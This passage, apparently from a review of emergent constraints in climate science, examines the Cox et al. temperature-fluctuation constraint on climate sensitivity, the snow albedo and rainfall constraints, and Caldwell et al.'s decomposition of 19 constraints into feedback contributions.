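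Rypdal, Fredriksen and colleagues, in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity is an artefact of historical forcing*, doubted the significance of this agreement because the slope depends on the width of the window. Cox and colleagues had tried a range of widths and settled on 55 years, where the uncertainty was smallest and the slope also came closest to the prediction. Rypdal and colleagues got central estimates of 3.4 degrees with a 5-year window, 2.5 with 25 years and 2.9 with 75 years. A window of several decades makes physical sense, since it should remove slow warming and keep fast fluctuations. But a match at a width chosen partly for its good results is weaker evidence than one at a width fixed in advance.

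They also objected to the intercept. In the formula, S is zero when Ψ is zero, but the line fitted to the models does not pass through the origin, and the theory does not explain why. The observed Ψ is about 0.13, so a slope of 12.1 accounts for only about 1.6 of the 2.8 degrees. The remaining 1.2 degrees come from the intercept, which is based solely on the fit to the 16 models.

### Warming left in the record

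The derivation assumes that only random (white) noise disturbs the temperature. The real record also contains responses to greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and aerosols, the fine particles that mostly cool the climate by reflecting sunlight. Subtracting a straight-line trend from each window doesn't remove a sudden volcanic cooling or a change in the pace of warming. RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, added that the Sun's 11-year cycle and slow variations in how the ocean takes up heat also make the white-noise assumption doubtful.

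Brown, Stolpe and Caldeira (2018), among others, showed in *Assumptions for emergent constraints* that the procedure left some of these responses in the data. Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024) reported in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* that better methods of removing them slightly weakened the correlation.

Po-Chedley, Proistosescu and colleagues (2018), in *Climate constraint reflects forced signal*, tested the theory on control runs, simulations in which greenhouse gases, the Sun and volcanoes do not change. The relation still held, with a correlation of 0.80, when they used each model's entire run. But these runs can be much longer than the historical record, so they also repeatedly drew 137-year stretches, and only about 7% of those samples matched the original correlation of 0.77. This suggests that a record as short as ours contains too little information about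 random variability, and that much of the strength of the historical result came from outside influences.

The slope was different too. Applying the observed Ψ to the control runs gave a 95% range of 2.6 to 5.4 degrees. This is a poor estimate of the Earth's sensitivity, because volcanoes and greenhouse gases affect the observed Ψ but not the simulated values. The range does show how much the estimate depends on those effects.

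Rypdal and colleagues repeated the original analysis using only data from 1880 to 1975, leaving out the decades of fastest warming. The estimate became 3.2 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.7. The models' sensitivities averaged 3.3 degrees with the same standard deviation, so the observations had added almost no information.

In *Cox et al. reply* (2018), Cox, Williamson and colleagues accepted that their procedure leaves some outside influence in the record, but argued that this helps. When every model is subject to the same influence, the more sensitive models respond more strongly, so their values of Ψ spread out in order of sensitivity. They showed this in ensembles of simple models. In *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints* (2018), Williamson, Cox and Nijsse found further support in complex models. After they divided Ψ by an estimate of the total disturbance in each run,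 the slopes for control and historical runs became very similar, as the formula predicts.

The reply is plausible, but it replaces part of the mechanism. The constraint now depends both on how the climate recovers from random weather and on the models and the Earth having had nearly the same history of external forcing. Cox and colleagues had noted that this history differs between models. Po-Chedley and colleagues suggest that Ψ may constrain sensitivity indirectly, through aerosols, the response to volcanoes or the warming trend. Any of these might produce a real constraint, but each would need its own derivation.

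### Fast fluctuations and slow feedbacks

The formula for S is a version of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, a result from statistical physics that links a system's spontaneous fluctuations to its response to a small outside push. A weight hanging from a spring and disturbed by random gusts of air shows the idea. A stiff spring keeps the weight's movements small, and it also stretches little when someone adds a second weight. Someone who knew the strength of the gusts could therefore predict the stretch from the movements, without adding the second weight. Einstein used this kind of reasoning to explain the jittering of tiny particles in water, and Leith proposed applying it to the climate in 1975.

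The theorem holds strictly only for small perturbations to linear systems near equilibrium. Williamson and colleagues point out in their review of emergent constraints that applying it also requires a much longer climate record than we have, and that the average climate has been changing during the period our record covers.

Slow feedbacks are a more basic difficulty, because a fluctuation that fades in a few years can reveal only the feedbacks that act within those years. Suppose λ is 1.5 for such fluctuations but falls to 1.0 over a century as the pattern of ocean warming shifts and changes the clouds. With a Q₂ₓ of 3.6, the sensitivity estimated from the fluctuations would be 2.4 degrees, while the true value would be 3.6. Cox and colleagues mention such changing feedbacks as a weakness of estimates based on historical warming. Estimates based on fluctuations lasting a few years are at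 least as vulnerable to them.

An emergent constraint can tolerate some of this. If λ falls by a similar proportion in every model and in nature, the fitted slope will account for the change. The constraint becomes less reliable if the slow feedbacks vary independently of the fast ones, or if the Earth has a slow feedback that the models lack.

The one-box model omits the deep ocean, another slow part of the system, so Williamson, Cox and Nijsse added a second box beneath the first. When other researchers had fitted this two-box model to the CMIP models, the surface typically responded within about four years and the deep ocean over about 250. Because the fast response dominates Ψ, sensitivity stayed roughly, though no longer exactly, proportional to Ψ over the range of the CMIP models.

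Annan and colleagues showed that the relation breaks down at high sensitivity when the model includes a deep ocean, because a warm surface then loses heat downwards as well as to space. In their standard settings, the downward loss is 0.91 watts per square metre for each degree and the loss to space is 3.7/S, where S is the climate sensitivity. The total is 2.39 for a sensitivity of 2.5 degrees, 1.65 for 5 degrees and 1.28 for 10 degrees. Doubling the sensitivity from 5 to 10 degrees halves the loss to space but lowers the total by only 22%, so the fluctuations hardly change. Ψ rises steadily up to a sensitivity of about 4 or 5 degrees and then levels off, so it is least informative about the dangerous high values. They also found that Ψ varies more linearly with the transient climate response than with climate sensitivity.

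They also ran the simple model 1,000 times at each of several sensitivities to see how much Ψ varies by chance. The spread was wide and grew with sensitivity. A simulated climate with a sensitivity of 5 degrees could easily produce a Ψ of 0.1 over 150 years, which is the average Ψ at a sensitivity of 2.5 degrees. The usual straight-line fit assumes equal scatter everywhere, so it understates the chance that a modest Ψ came from a sensitive climate.

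They obtained a 95% range of 0.9 to 5.1 degrees, compared with 1.6 to 4.0 in the original study, using the observed Ψ of 0.13 and allowing for uncertainty in the simple model's other constants. The width of their range is more informative than its position, because the CMIP models tend to have a slightly lower Ψ than the simple model at the same sensitivity. Even this width assumes that the simple model describes the climate perfectly.

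### A new generation of models

The relation did badly in an out-of-sample test on the sixth generation of CMIP models. Williamson and colleagues reported in 2024 that the correlation was 0.66 in 15 fifth-generation models and 0.31 in 33 sixth-generation ones. Three of the four researchers had produced the original constraint. They listed the assumptions in their derivation and checked them one at a time.

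The assumption about noise had failed. The correlation between σ_Q and sensitivity was only −0.09 in the fifth generation but −0.58 in the sixth. More sensitive models in the sixth generation therefore tended to have weaker noise, which lowered their Ψ and hid the relation. The ratio Q₂ₓ/σ_Q had not been close to constant in the fifth generation either, where the estimates imply values from about 4.4 to 10.7, but those differences were unrelated to sensitivity and mostly added scatter.

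When they divided Ψ by each model's σ_Q, the result correlated with sensitivity at 0.77 in the fifth generation of models and 0.71 in the sixth. They conclude that the theory still applies but no longer yields a usable constraint, because nobody knows how to measure the Earth's σ_Q.

This recovery is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears. They calculated σ_Q from the equation σ_Q² = 2λCσ_T², taking λ from each model's response to a quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Substituting that into the new observable gives

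$$\frac{\Psi}{\sigma_Q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\lambda C\,(-\ln\alpha)}}.$$

The size of the temperature fluctuations has cancelled out, and λ has appeared. Since sensitivity is Q₂ₓ/λ, λ now affects both axes of the graph. Some correlation would therefore be likely even if temperature fluctuations contained no information about sensitivity. An estimate of σ_Q that did not use λ would allow a much better test.

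The predicted and fitted slopes no longer matched closely either. Across both generations, in historical and control runs together, the constant that should have been √2 was about twice that. The two-box model reduced the excess to about 30%. Williamson and colleagues accept that simple theory predicts the form of the relation better than its slope, and they recommend taking the slope from the complex models.

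The IPCC's 2021 report narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity to 2.5–4 degrees, with a best estimate of 3. The 2018 estimate of 2.8 falls inside that range and may be about right. That would not validate the method, because the average of the 16 original models was also close to 3.

### What a derivation leaves to be tested

Cox and colleagues derived Ψ before looking for a correlation, which gave them some protection against a chance correlation because they did not search thousands of variables for a good predictor. They still had to choose a window, a period and a set of models. Po-Chedley and colleagues reported that adding six models that Cox's team had listed but left out of the main analysis lowered the share of variation that Ψ explains from 59% to 42%.

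A derivation also makes a failure easier to investigate. Williamson and colleagues cite a study that retested 11 constraints from the fifth generation of climate models and found that nearly all had weakened in the sixth. Many of the 11 have no simple theory behind them, so researchers have no list of assumptions to check.

How much a derivation leaves uncertain depends on the quantity. The review by Williamson and colleagues applies the same kind of equation to something that follows the seasons. If the driving influence rises and falls with frequency ω, and the quantity adjusts with a timescale τ, then

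$$\text{long-term sensitivity} = \frac{\text{seasonal swing in the quantity}}{\text{seasonal swing in the driver}}\times\sqrt{1+\omega^2\tau^2}.$$

For a quantity that adjusts in 18 days, the square root is about 1.05, so the seasonal ratio is close to the value being estimated. The square root rises to about 25 if adjustment takes four years, and any error in τ then matters a great deal. Snow cover adjusts quickly, and scientists can measure both seasonal swings, so the calculation doesn't depend on an unobserved σ_Q. A feedback that works only over decades could still make the result wrong, but the theory is tied much more directly to measurements than it is for Ψ.

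Even a correct derivation can fail to identify the physical cause of the spread. In the one-box model, λ combines the effects of clouds, snow, water vapour and everything else that alters the planet's heat loss, so two models can differ in λ for different reasons. Caldwell and colleagues traced most of the correlation between Ψ and sensitivity to the sunlight that clouds reflect, which does not appear in the derivation.

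## Tracing the differences between models to the proposed process

To find the source of an emergent relationship, researchers can split the models' projections into parts, find the parts on which the models disagree, and check whether the disagreement comes from the process in the proposed explanation. For snow, they have traced the disagreement to particular settings in the models' code. For rainfall, they have traced much of it to one kind of formula. Climate sensitivity depends on so many processes that a similar effort could trace the disagreement only to broad categories, such as the effect of clouds on sunlight.

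### Snow in spring and snow over a century

A surface's albedo is the fraction of sunlight it reflects. Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback in future climate change*, measured the strength of the snow feedback over northern land in 17 models. They concentrated on spring, when snow still covers a lot of land and the sunlight is already strong, and wrote the feedback as a product:

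$$\text{extra sunlight absorbed per degree} = -I\;\frac{\partial\alpha_p}{\partial\alpha_s}\;\frac{\Delta\alpha_s}{\Delta T_s}.$$

Here *I* is the incoming sunlight, α_s is the albedo of the ground, and α_p is the albedo of the planet as seen from space. ∂α_p/∂α_s is the fraction of a change in the ground's albedo that can still be seen from space through the atmosphere. Δα_s/ΔT_s is the change in the ground's albedo for each degree of warming, which is negative, so the minus sign in the equation makes the feedback positive.

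The atmosphere's effect was similar across the models. In most of them, a change in the ground's albedo produced a change about half as large in the planet's albedo, give or take 10%. This ratio varied little even though the models simulate clouds very differently, because clear air has the most influence on it and the models simulate the passage of sunlight through clear air in much the same way. The ground's response, however, varied by a factor of three, so any explanation for the spread in this feedback has to concern the land surface.

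Hall and Qu then calculated how albedo responds to temperature in two ways for each model. For the seasonal value, X, they divided the drop in albedo from April to May by the rise in temperature over the same period. For the long-term value, Y, they divided the change in April albedo between the twentieth and twenty-second centuries by the change in April temperature. X accounted for 92% of the variance in Y, and the fitted line had a slope close to one, so a model whose land loses one percentage point of albedo per degree in spring also loses about one point per degree over two centuries. Hall and Qu infer that snow adjusts to temperature so quickly that its spring melt closely resembles its long-term retreat.

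The slope is more informative here than the correlation because the explanation predicts the slope's value. If the same process acts in the same way on both timescales, *a* and *b* in the shared-cause equations are equal and the slope should be one. The line should also pass through the origin, since a model with no feedback in spring should have none over a century. Both predictions held in 25 CMIP5 models. The slope was 1.11, which was not significantly different from one, and the intercept was not significantly different from zero. The correlation was 0.86. The constraint based on temperature fluctuations had no comparable theory to predict its intercept.

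To estimate the real value of X, Hall and Qu combined nearly 20 years of satellite measurements of albedo with temperature records. Three models came very close to the observed range, eleven had a feedback that was too weak, and three had a feedback that was somewhat too strong. The temperatures are reliable, but the albedo is less certain because the satellites measured reflected light in a single visible channel, and converting that to all wavelengths required an assumed relation. Still, the models with the weakest feedback could be right only if the satellites overestimated the drop in albedo from April to May by a factor of two.

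### Why snowy land is brighter in some models

The close match between spring and century shows that the same thing is probably happening in both, but not what makes one model's feedback three times as strong as another's. The ground's response has two parts:

$$\frac{\Delta\alpha_s}{\Delta T_s}\approx(\alpha_{\text{snow}}-\alpha_{\text{bare}})\frac{\Delta c}{\Delta T_s}+c\,\frac{\Delta\alpha_{\text{snow}}}{\Delta T_s},$$

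where *c* is the fraction of land under snow. One part comes from snow disappearing and exposing darker ground. The other comes from the remaining snow getting darker as it warms. Fletcher, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Using models and satellite observations to evaluate the strength of snow albedo feedback*, cite an earlier breakdown of the simulated feedback that attributed 80% to the contrast between snowy and bare land and 20% to the darkening of snow. They contrast it with newer work that used data on snow cover, so the split may not be settled.

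Splitting the average feedback into parts doesn't explain the differences between models. Suppose two models both lose snow from 2% of the land for each degree of warming, and bare ground has an albedo of 0.2 in both. If snowy land has an albedo of 0.7 in one model, exposing the ground lowers the average albedo by 1.0 percentage point per degree. If it has an albedo of 0.4 in the other, the drop is only 0.4 points. The first model's feedback is therefore two and a half times as strong in both May and 2150, even though snow retreats equally fast in the two models.

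This is close to what happens. In 2006, Hall and Qu found preliminary evidence linking the feedback to the albedo that each model prescribes for deep snow. In the 25 fifth-generation models, the albedo of snow-covered land ranged from 0.39 to 0.75 and correlated strongly with the feedback. The models also differed in nearly the same places in both settings. This matters because a regional average can look right when errors in different places cancel, as they did with the southern-hemisphere clouds.

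The albedo of 0.39 is very low for snow because it describes snow-covered land, which includes forests whose dark branches stick out above the snow. Models differ widely in how much of the snow their trees hide. According to *Investigating the spread of surface albedo in snow covered forests*, the wrong type of plant or faulty formulas for leaf area can explain why some fifth-generation models were too bright over the northern forests in winter. Thackeray, Qu and Hall (2018), in *Why Do Models Produce Spread in Snow Albedo Feedback?*, attribute most of the spread in the feedback to differences in how models represent snowpack, vegetation and albedo.

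In this explanation, a modeller's choice about trees and snow affects the brightness of snowy land, which affects the feedback in both spring and the distant future. Each link has its own evidence. For example, someone could check the brightness of a snowy forest without knowing anything about climate change.

Thackeray, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6*, found the relation as strong in the next generation of models as before. A similar relation for sea ice also reappeared, although it was slightly weaker and had somewhat different characteristics. The 2018 study had reported early signs that the spread between models would shrink, but it stayed about as wide as in the fifth generation because a few models simulated snow cover, albedo or ice thickness poorly.

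Even a perfect snow constraint would do little to narrow estimates of climate sensitivity. The 2021 study estimates the combined northern feedback from snow and sea ice at 0.25 ± 0.05 watts per square metre per degree, with each contributing about half. In the earlier example, the planet lost an extra 1.2 watts per square metre for each degree of warming and had a sensitivity of 3.0 degrees. Changing that heat loss by 0.05 moves the sensitivity only to about 2.9 or 3.1 degrees. The constraint is more useful regionally, because the feedback may account for nearly half the simulated warming over large parts of the northern continents.

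### Rainfall and the absorption of sunlight

Warmer air can hold about 7% more water vapour per degree, but global rainfall increases much more slowly. The reason is energy. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses into rain, and the atmosphere has to get rid of that heat, mainly by emitting infrared radiation. Leaving aside the small change in direct heating from the ground, the budget for each degree of warming is

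$$\text{extra heat from rain} = \text{extra infrared loss} - \text{extra sunlight absorbed}.$$

The budget includes sunlight because water vapour absorbs some of it. A warmer, moister atmosphere absorbs more, which offsets part of the extra infrared loss that would otherwise allow more rain.

Suppose that condensation currently releases 80 watts per square metre and that infrared loss grows by 2.4 watts per degree of warming. If a model's atmosphere absorbs an extra 0.8 watts of sunlight, 1.6 watts remain for additional rain, and rainfall increases by 2.0%. In a model that absorbs an extra 1.2 watts, rainfall increases by only 1.5%. These figures are invented, but real models differ in this way, and by more. DeAngelis, Qu and colleagues (2015), in *An observational radiative constraint on hydrologic cycle intensification*, report that the increase ranged from about 1% to 3% per degree in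 the models of the time.

DeAngelis and colleagues traced a substantial part of this range to a single property, the amount of additional sunlight a model's atmosphere absorbs when it contains more water vapour. This property can be observed because the amount of vapour in the air already varies. The models differed considerably in this property, and the researchers connected the differences to the parameterisations that compute how radiation passes through the air. Water vapour absorbs light at too many separate wavelengths for a climate model to treat one by one, so modellers group them, and some groupings are more accurate than others.

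On average, the models absorbed too little additional sunlight and so produced too much additional rain. DeAngelis and colleagues estimate that correcting this could reduce the spread in the rainfall increase by about 35% and the average increase by almost 40%. Physicists can check absorption more exactly than most cloud processes, by calculating it wavelength by wavelength and comparing the result with a model's formula. They can therefore find the error without using rainfall projections.

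The tracing is less complete than for snow, because about two-thirds of the spread would remain after the correction. The remaining spread comes from other influences on the atmosphere's energy budget, including clouds and infrared radiation. In the shared-cause equations, it corresponds to a large *v*, the part of Y that the proposed process does not control.

A large *v* makes the correlation sensitive to changes in the ensemble. Suppose X measures the process perfectly, and the process and everything else each contribute 4 units of variance to Y. The correlation between X and Y is then √(4/8), or 0.71. If modellers improve their absorption formulas until the process contributes only 1 unit, the correlation drops to √(1/5), or 0.45, even though the mechanism and the slope of the line haven't changed.

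*The Global-Mean Precipitation Response to CO2-Induced Warming in CMIP6 Models* (2020) reports that the constraint's correlation weakened in the sixth generation of models. Better formulas for the absorption of sunlight in clear skies may be part of the reason, but they can't have removed all the differences between models, because Lee, Kim and Kang (2025) still describe this absorption as substantially uncertain in *Enhanced shortwave absorption by water vapor increases effective climate sensitivity*. Comparing the slopes in this generation and the previous one would help to distinguish an improvement in the models from a fault in the explanation.

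The 2020 study also tested a mechanism expected to link rainfall to climate sensitivity through low clouds. The mechanism was present in the new models but explained little of the difference in rainfall between them, and rainfall increase per degree did not correlate with climate sensitivity in either generation of models.

### Splitting a correlation into parts

Caldwell and colleagues developed a method for identifying which feedbacks produce a given correlation with climate sensitivity, and applied it to 19 published constraints.

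As in the one-box model, climate sensitivity is Q/λ, where Q is now the extra energy from doubled carbon dioxide and λ again includes all the feedbacks. For small differences between models, each feedback's effect on sensitivity is roughly separate, so

$$\mathrm{ECS}'\approx\frac{Q'}{\bar\lambda}+\frac{\bar Q}{\bar\lambda^{2}}\sum_i f_i'.$$

ECS stands for climate sensitivity. Bars mark averages across the ensemble, and primes mark one model's departure from the average. The strength of feedback *i* is *f_i*, which is positive if the feedback strengthens warming. With an average Q of 3.6 and an average λ of 1.2, the factor in front of the sum is 2.5. A model whose cloud feedback is 0.2 stronger than average should then have a sensitivity about 0.5 degrees above average. The exact difference is 0.6 degrees, because reducing λ to 1.0 raises the sensitivity from 3.0 to 3.6. Caldwell and colleagues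 put such discrepancies into separate error terms, which were generally small.

Each term on the right is a number of degrees. Call it T_j, where *j* stands for a particular feedback, the carbon dioxide forcing Q, or an error. Covariances add, so the correlation between an observable and climate sensitivity splits into

$$\mathrm{corr}(X,\mathrm{ECS})=\sum_j\frac{\sigma(T_j)}{\sigma(\mathrm{ECS})}\,\mathrm{corr}(X,T_j).$$

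Here σ is the standard deviation across the models. The fraction is a weight that is large if process *j* makes the models' sensitivities differ a lot. The correlation after it measures how closely the observable follows that process. An observable can correlate strongly with climate sensitivity only if it follows processes with substantial weights.

Suppose climate sensitivity has just two terms, clouds and forcing, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.5 degrees. Models with stronger cloud feedback tend to have weaker forcing in this example, with a correlation of −0.5. The variance of climate sensitivity is then 0.64 + 0.25 − 0.40 = 0.49, so its standard deviation is 0.7. The weights are 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 for clouds and 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for forcing.

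| | Correlation with cloud term | Correlation with forcing term | Contribution of clouds | Contribution of forcing | Correlation with ECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable A | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.66 |
| Observable B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

Observables A and B would look equally good on a graph against climate sensitivity. If the proposed explanation for both were based on clouds, the breakdown would support it for A, but nearly half of B's correlation comes from differences in forcing, which the explanation does not cover.

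The weight for clouds exceeds one both in this example and in the real ensembles, where Caldwell and colleagues found averages of 1.16 in CMIP3 and 1.22 in CMIP5. Correlations still cannot exceed one, because other terms partly cancel the cloud term. Caldwell and colleagues considered a process dominant only if its contribution was at least twice as large as any other, unless there was a good physical reason for an exception. Observable A passes this test, since its largest contribution is 0.80 and the next largest is 0.14, but B fails.

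The threshold of two is a rule of thumb, and the result depends partly on how finely the processes are divided. Caldwell and colleagues could separate the effect of clouds on sunlight from their effect on infrared radiation for the fifth generation, but had only the total for the third. An observable that follows both cloud effects equally would therefore pass with the older data and fail with the newer. However, they report that the newer breakdowns were more complicated even with the two cloud effects combined.

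### Where on Earth the correlation comes from

Many explanations concern a particular region, so the method has a version that divides each contribution geographically:

$$\frac{\sigma(T_j)}{\sigma(\mathrm{ECS})}\,\mathrm{corr}(X,T_j)=\sum_k\frac{w_k\,\sigma(T_{jk})}{\sigma(\mathrm{ECS})}\,\mathrm{corr}(X,T_{jk}).$$

The index *k* labels the boxes of the model grid, w_k is a box's share of the Earth's surface, and T_jk is the local value of T_j. Suppose that in a region covering a tenth of the planet, the local value for clouds has a standard deviation of 4.2 degrees and a correlation of 0.8 with observable A. The region contributes 0.1 × 4.2/0.7 × 0.8 = 0.48, more than half of the 0.80 that clouds contribute worldwide for A.

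Three real constraints show how the two breakdowns work together. The signs in the table are reversed where necessary to make every total positive.

| Observable | Clouds | Forcing | Everything else | Correlation with ECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the reflectivity of tropical low clouds as the sea warms | 0.87 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Large-scale mixing of air near the surface with air above, over tropical oceans | 0.46 | −0.15 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
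| Latitude of the southern edge of the tropical circulation | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

Clouds make the largest contribution to all three. The proposed explanation for the circulation constraint is that clearer subtropical skies replace cloudy midlatitude ones as the tropics expand. A model whose tropical circulation already reaches far south has less cloudy area to lose. The replacement should happen mainly between about 28 and 48 degrees south. That band contributed more to this constraint's correlation than to the others, but most of the correlation came from elsewhere. Caldwell and colleagues left the constraint unconfirmed.

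They were more lenient with the other two, which they judged credible. The reflectivity constraint concerns low clouds over the eastern subtropical oceans, but clouds near the equator, where air rises, had an unexpectedly large role. The mixing constraint uses data from the tropical Atlantic and East Pacific, but the West Pacific contributed even more to its correlation. This mismatch is harder to count against the mixing constraint because its explanation is unclear about where the clouds should change, so a test like this favors vaguer explanations.

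The negative contributions from forcing may be partly an artifact. For the fifth-generation models, Caldwell and colleagues estimated forcing and feedback from the same graph, which plots the planet's energy imbalance against its warming after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The forcing is where the fitted line starts, and the feedback is its slope. An error that tilts the line can therefore change both estimates so that they appear to offset each other. In the maps, the contributions of forcing and clouds almost perfectly opposed each other across the tropics, which is consistent with such an error. Estimating forcing from separate runs with fixed sea temperatures would test whether the offset is an artifact.

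### The verdicts on 19 constraints

Caldwell and colleagues combined these breakdowns with a check on whether each correlation survived in other sets of models.

| Verdict | Number | Observables |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | 4 | Large-scale mixing over tropical oceans; shallowness of tropical low clouds; seasonal response of low-cloud cover to sea temperature; response of low-cloud reflectivity to sea temperature |
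| Not credible | 6 | Seasonal temperature swing; energy balance of the southern hemisphere; humidity in a dry zone and in a moist zone of the tropics; small-scale mixing; sum of small-scale and large-scale mixing |
| Ambiguous | 3 | Southern edge of the tropical circulation; response of subtropical cloud sheets to sea temperature; size and persistence of temperature fluctuations |
| No testable explanation | 6 | Two measures of how cloud varies between warm and cold regions; two measures of error in simulated clouds; error in tropical humidity; misplaced band of tropical rain |

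Five of the constraints predated the fifth-generation models, so those models provided a fresh test. Only the contrast in cloudiness that Volodin reported kept a strong correlation with climate sensitivity. The correlations for the two humidity measures weakened from −0.81 and 0.65 to −0.26 and 0.15 in 23 new models. Maps of the new correlations showed that the moist zone had lost its relation with climate sensitivity entirely, while the dry zone's relation had weakened and moved towards the surface. The original researchers had chosen both zones because the correlations there were the largest, which tends to select chance correlations.

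The three mixing measures come from a single 2014 proposal by Sherwood, Bony and Dufresne. Low clouds over the ocean depend on moist air near the surface, and mixing with the drier air above removes some of that moisture. The energy budget limits the increase in rainfall, and in the evaporation that balances it, to about 2% per degree of warming, while the moisture of the air near the surface increases by 7 to 8%. Nobody had shown that the mixing rate would stay constant, but if it does, mixing will carry away 7 to 8% more moisture per degree while evaporation supplies only about 2% more. The low clouds should then shrink, especially in models that already have a lot of mixing.

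One of the measures uses air movements that the model grid can resolve. Another uses differences in temperature and humidity as an indirect sign of mixing by smaller storms, which a parameterisation has to represent. In the fifth generation of models, their correlations with climate sensitivity were similar, at 0.40 and 0.37. But the large-scale measure's correlation came mainly from the effect of clouds on sunlight, as the explanation requires, while most of the small-scale measure's correlation came from other terms. Adding the two measures gave a correlation of 0.65, so the sum would have been chosen over either part on correlation alone. Caldwell and colleagues rejected it because only half of it had a credible explanation.

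The constraint based on subtropical cloud sheets had the opposite problem. Its proposed mechanism is that cloud area shrinks as the sea warms, and this process did contribute to the correlation in the right regions, but a change in how strongly the clouds scatter sunlight cancelled much of the effect. The mechanism may be real even though the observable was a poor predictor of climate sensitivity in these models. The breakdown shows this, whereas a weak overall correlation alone could equally have meant that the mechanism was absent.

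The temperature fluctuation constraint is ambiguous for a different reason. Its proposed explanation doesn't specify a feedback or a region, so the method can't compare it with the differences between models.

### How much the verdicts depend on the choice of models

Caldwell and colleagues calculated the feedbacks by multiplying changes in quantities such as humidity by precomputed estimates of how those changes alter the planet's radiation. This shortcut works better for some models than for others, so at first they included only fifth-generation models in which it was accurate to within 15% under clear skies. Later they decided that a larger sample was worth the extra error and included the rest.

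This made little difference for 17 of the 19 constraints. But the correlation for subtropical cloud sheets weakened from −0.63 to −0.29, and the one for cloud shallowness rose from 0.05 to 0.38. In both cases, the models that had failed the accuracy test differed systematically from the others.

Cloud shallowness is one of the four credible constraints, but with the stricter selection there was almost no correlation to explain. Even a correlation of 0.38 falls short of the usual 95% significance threshold for 21 models, which is about 0.43 and assumes that all 21 are independent. Caldwell and colleagues call all their conclusions tentative because the samples are so small, but "tentative" seems too mild for this constraint.

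A credible constraint can also be of little practical use. The large-scale mixing measure has a correlation of 0.40 with climate sensitivity, so under the variance formula for emergent constraints, a perfect measurement of it would narrow the range of climate sensitivity by only about 8%. The two constraints based on how clouds respond to sea temperature have correlations of about −0.7, so they could narrow the range by roughly 30%.

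All four credible constraints point to a relatively high climate sensitivity. For example, only models with a sensitivity above 3.4 degrees match the observed large-scale mixing. The constraints' agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because all four concern tropical low clouds, two share the same explanation, and three correlate significantly with one another. Caldwell and colleagues thought the constraints might capture different processes affecting the same clouds, and they declined to combine them into one estimate until researchers understand how they are related.

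### Why a match to the cloud term is weak evidence

The breakdown is good at identifying explanations based on the wrong process, but much worse at confirming explanations that involve clouds. Clouds cause most of the spread in climate sensitivity, so almost anything that correlates strongly with climate sensitivity will also correlate with the cloud term.

In the two-term example, suppose an observable has no physical connection to the climate system's response but happens to correlate with climate sensitivity at 0.66. On average, that correlation will divide between the terms in proportion to each term's covariance with climate sensitivity, which is 0.64 − 0.20 = 0.44 for clouds and 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 for forcing. Clouds therefore contribute about 0.59 of the accidental correlation and forcing about 0.07. This easily passes the rule that one term should be twice as large as any other, and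 it seems to support any explanation based on clouds.

The maps have the same weakness. Caldwell and colleagues noticed that the contributions to a given term tended to come from the same places whichever constraint they examined. Clouds over the tropical Pacific vary greatly between models, so that region has a large weight for every observable. The map will therefore give some support to any explanation that involves the tropical Pacific, even if it is wrong. The map would be more convincing evidence if the expected region contributed more than it does for unrelated observables with similar correlations.

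The breakdown also cannot distinguish a cause from a coincidence in the code. It identifies which part of climate sensitivity varies with the observable, but not whether the process behind the observable causes that variation. In the two-lineage example, separate formulas determined X and Y. If the formula for Y had controlled low clouds, the whole correlation would have appeared in the cloud term, even though changing X would still have had no effect on Y.

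The weights are also specific to the ensemble. In the sixth generation, many models have a high climate sensitivity partly because of clouds outside the tropics, especially over the Southern Ocean. Even an observable that tracks tropical low clouds perfectly would miss this source of spread, so its correlation with climate sensitivity could fall. It would then be safer to use the observable to constrain only the tropical cloud feedback.

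"Low clouds" is a broad category. Stronger mixing with dry air, weaker turbulence that brings up less moisture, and a change in how clouds scatter light would all appear in the term for clouds and sunlight. The explanation for the two constraints based on sea temperature is more specific. In detailed simulations of small patches of cloud, Bretherton and Blossey found that warming increases the flow of moisture within the cloud layer, so the cloud draws in more dry air from above and thins. Caldwell and colleagues say researchers still need to show that the same process operates in climate models, which are much coarser.

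## Testing the mechanism by experiment and by measurement in nature

Tracing a correlation through an ensemble uses the models unchanged. Researchers can also alter a model and run it again, which comes much closer to a test of cause. In the shared-cause equations, raising θ alone by one unit should change X by *a* and Y by *b*, so the altered model should move along a line with slope *b/a*. If X changes and Y doesn't, the proposed process does not connect them, however strong the correlation was.

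Webb, Lock and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of parametrized convection on cloud feedback*, argue that comparisons between existing models can usually show only that the results agree with a hypothesis. Suppressing the process that the hypothesis describes can show that the hypothesis is wrong. An experimenter can do this gently, by changing a constant in a formula, or more drastically, by replacing the formula or switching it off. These experiments still test the mechanism only in models. Aircraft measurements of clouds near Barbados cast doubt on one mechanism that had good support in models.

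### Five hundred versions of one model

If researchers change only a few constants in a climate model, any change in X or Y must come from those constants. But the result may hold only for that model, as Klocke and two colleagues found in *Assessing the uncertainty in climate sensitivity* (2011). They made 500 versions of the climate model ECHAM5 by varying twelve uncertain constants at once, most of them related to clouds. They ran each version for a year, ranked the versions by how well they reproduced observed clouds, radiation and rainfall, and then calculated climate sensitivity for every tenth one.

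The overall ranking had no relation to climate sensitivity. The team then looked for places where the most and least sensitive versions differed, and found them over tropical oceans where air sinks and the lower atmosphere is moderately stable. These places cover about 2.5% of the globe. The error in the sunlight that clouds reflect there had a correlation of −0.53 with climate sensitivity, so the more accurate versions tended to be more sensitive. Giving the more accurate versions more weight raised the average sensitivity from 3.41 to 3.76 degrees and reduced the standard deviation by 23%.

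When the team applied the same measure to models from the third generation of CMIP, it did not separate the sensitive models from the others, and the weighting left the distribution unchanged. The team had good reason to expect the measure to work, because the 500 versions covered a similar range of sensitivities and errors to the CMIP models, and in both ensembles the sensitivity depended on how clouds changed the planet's energy balance.

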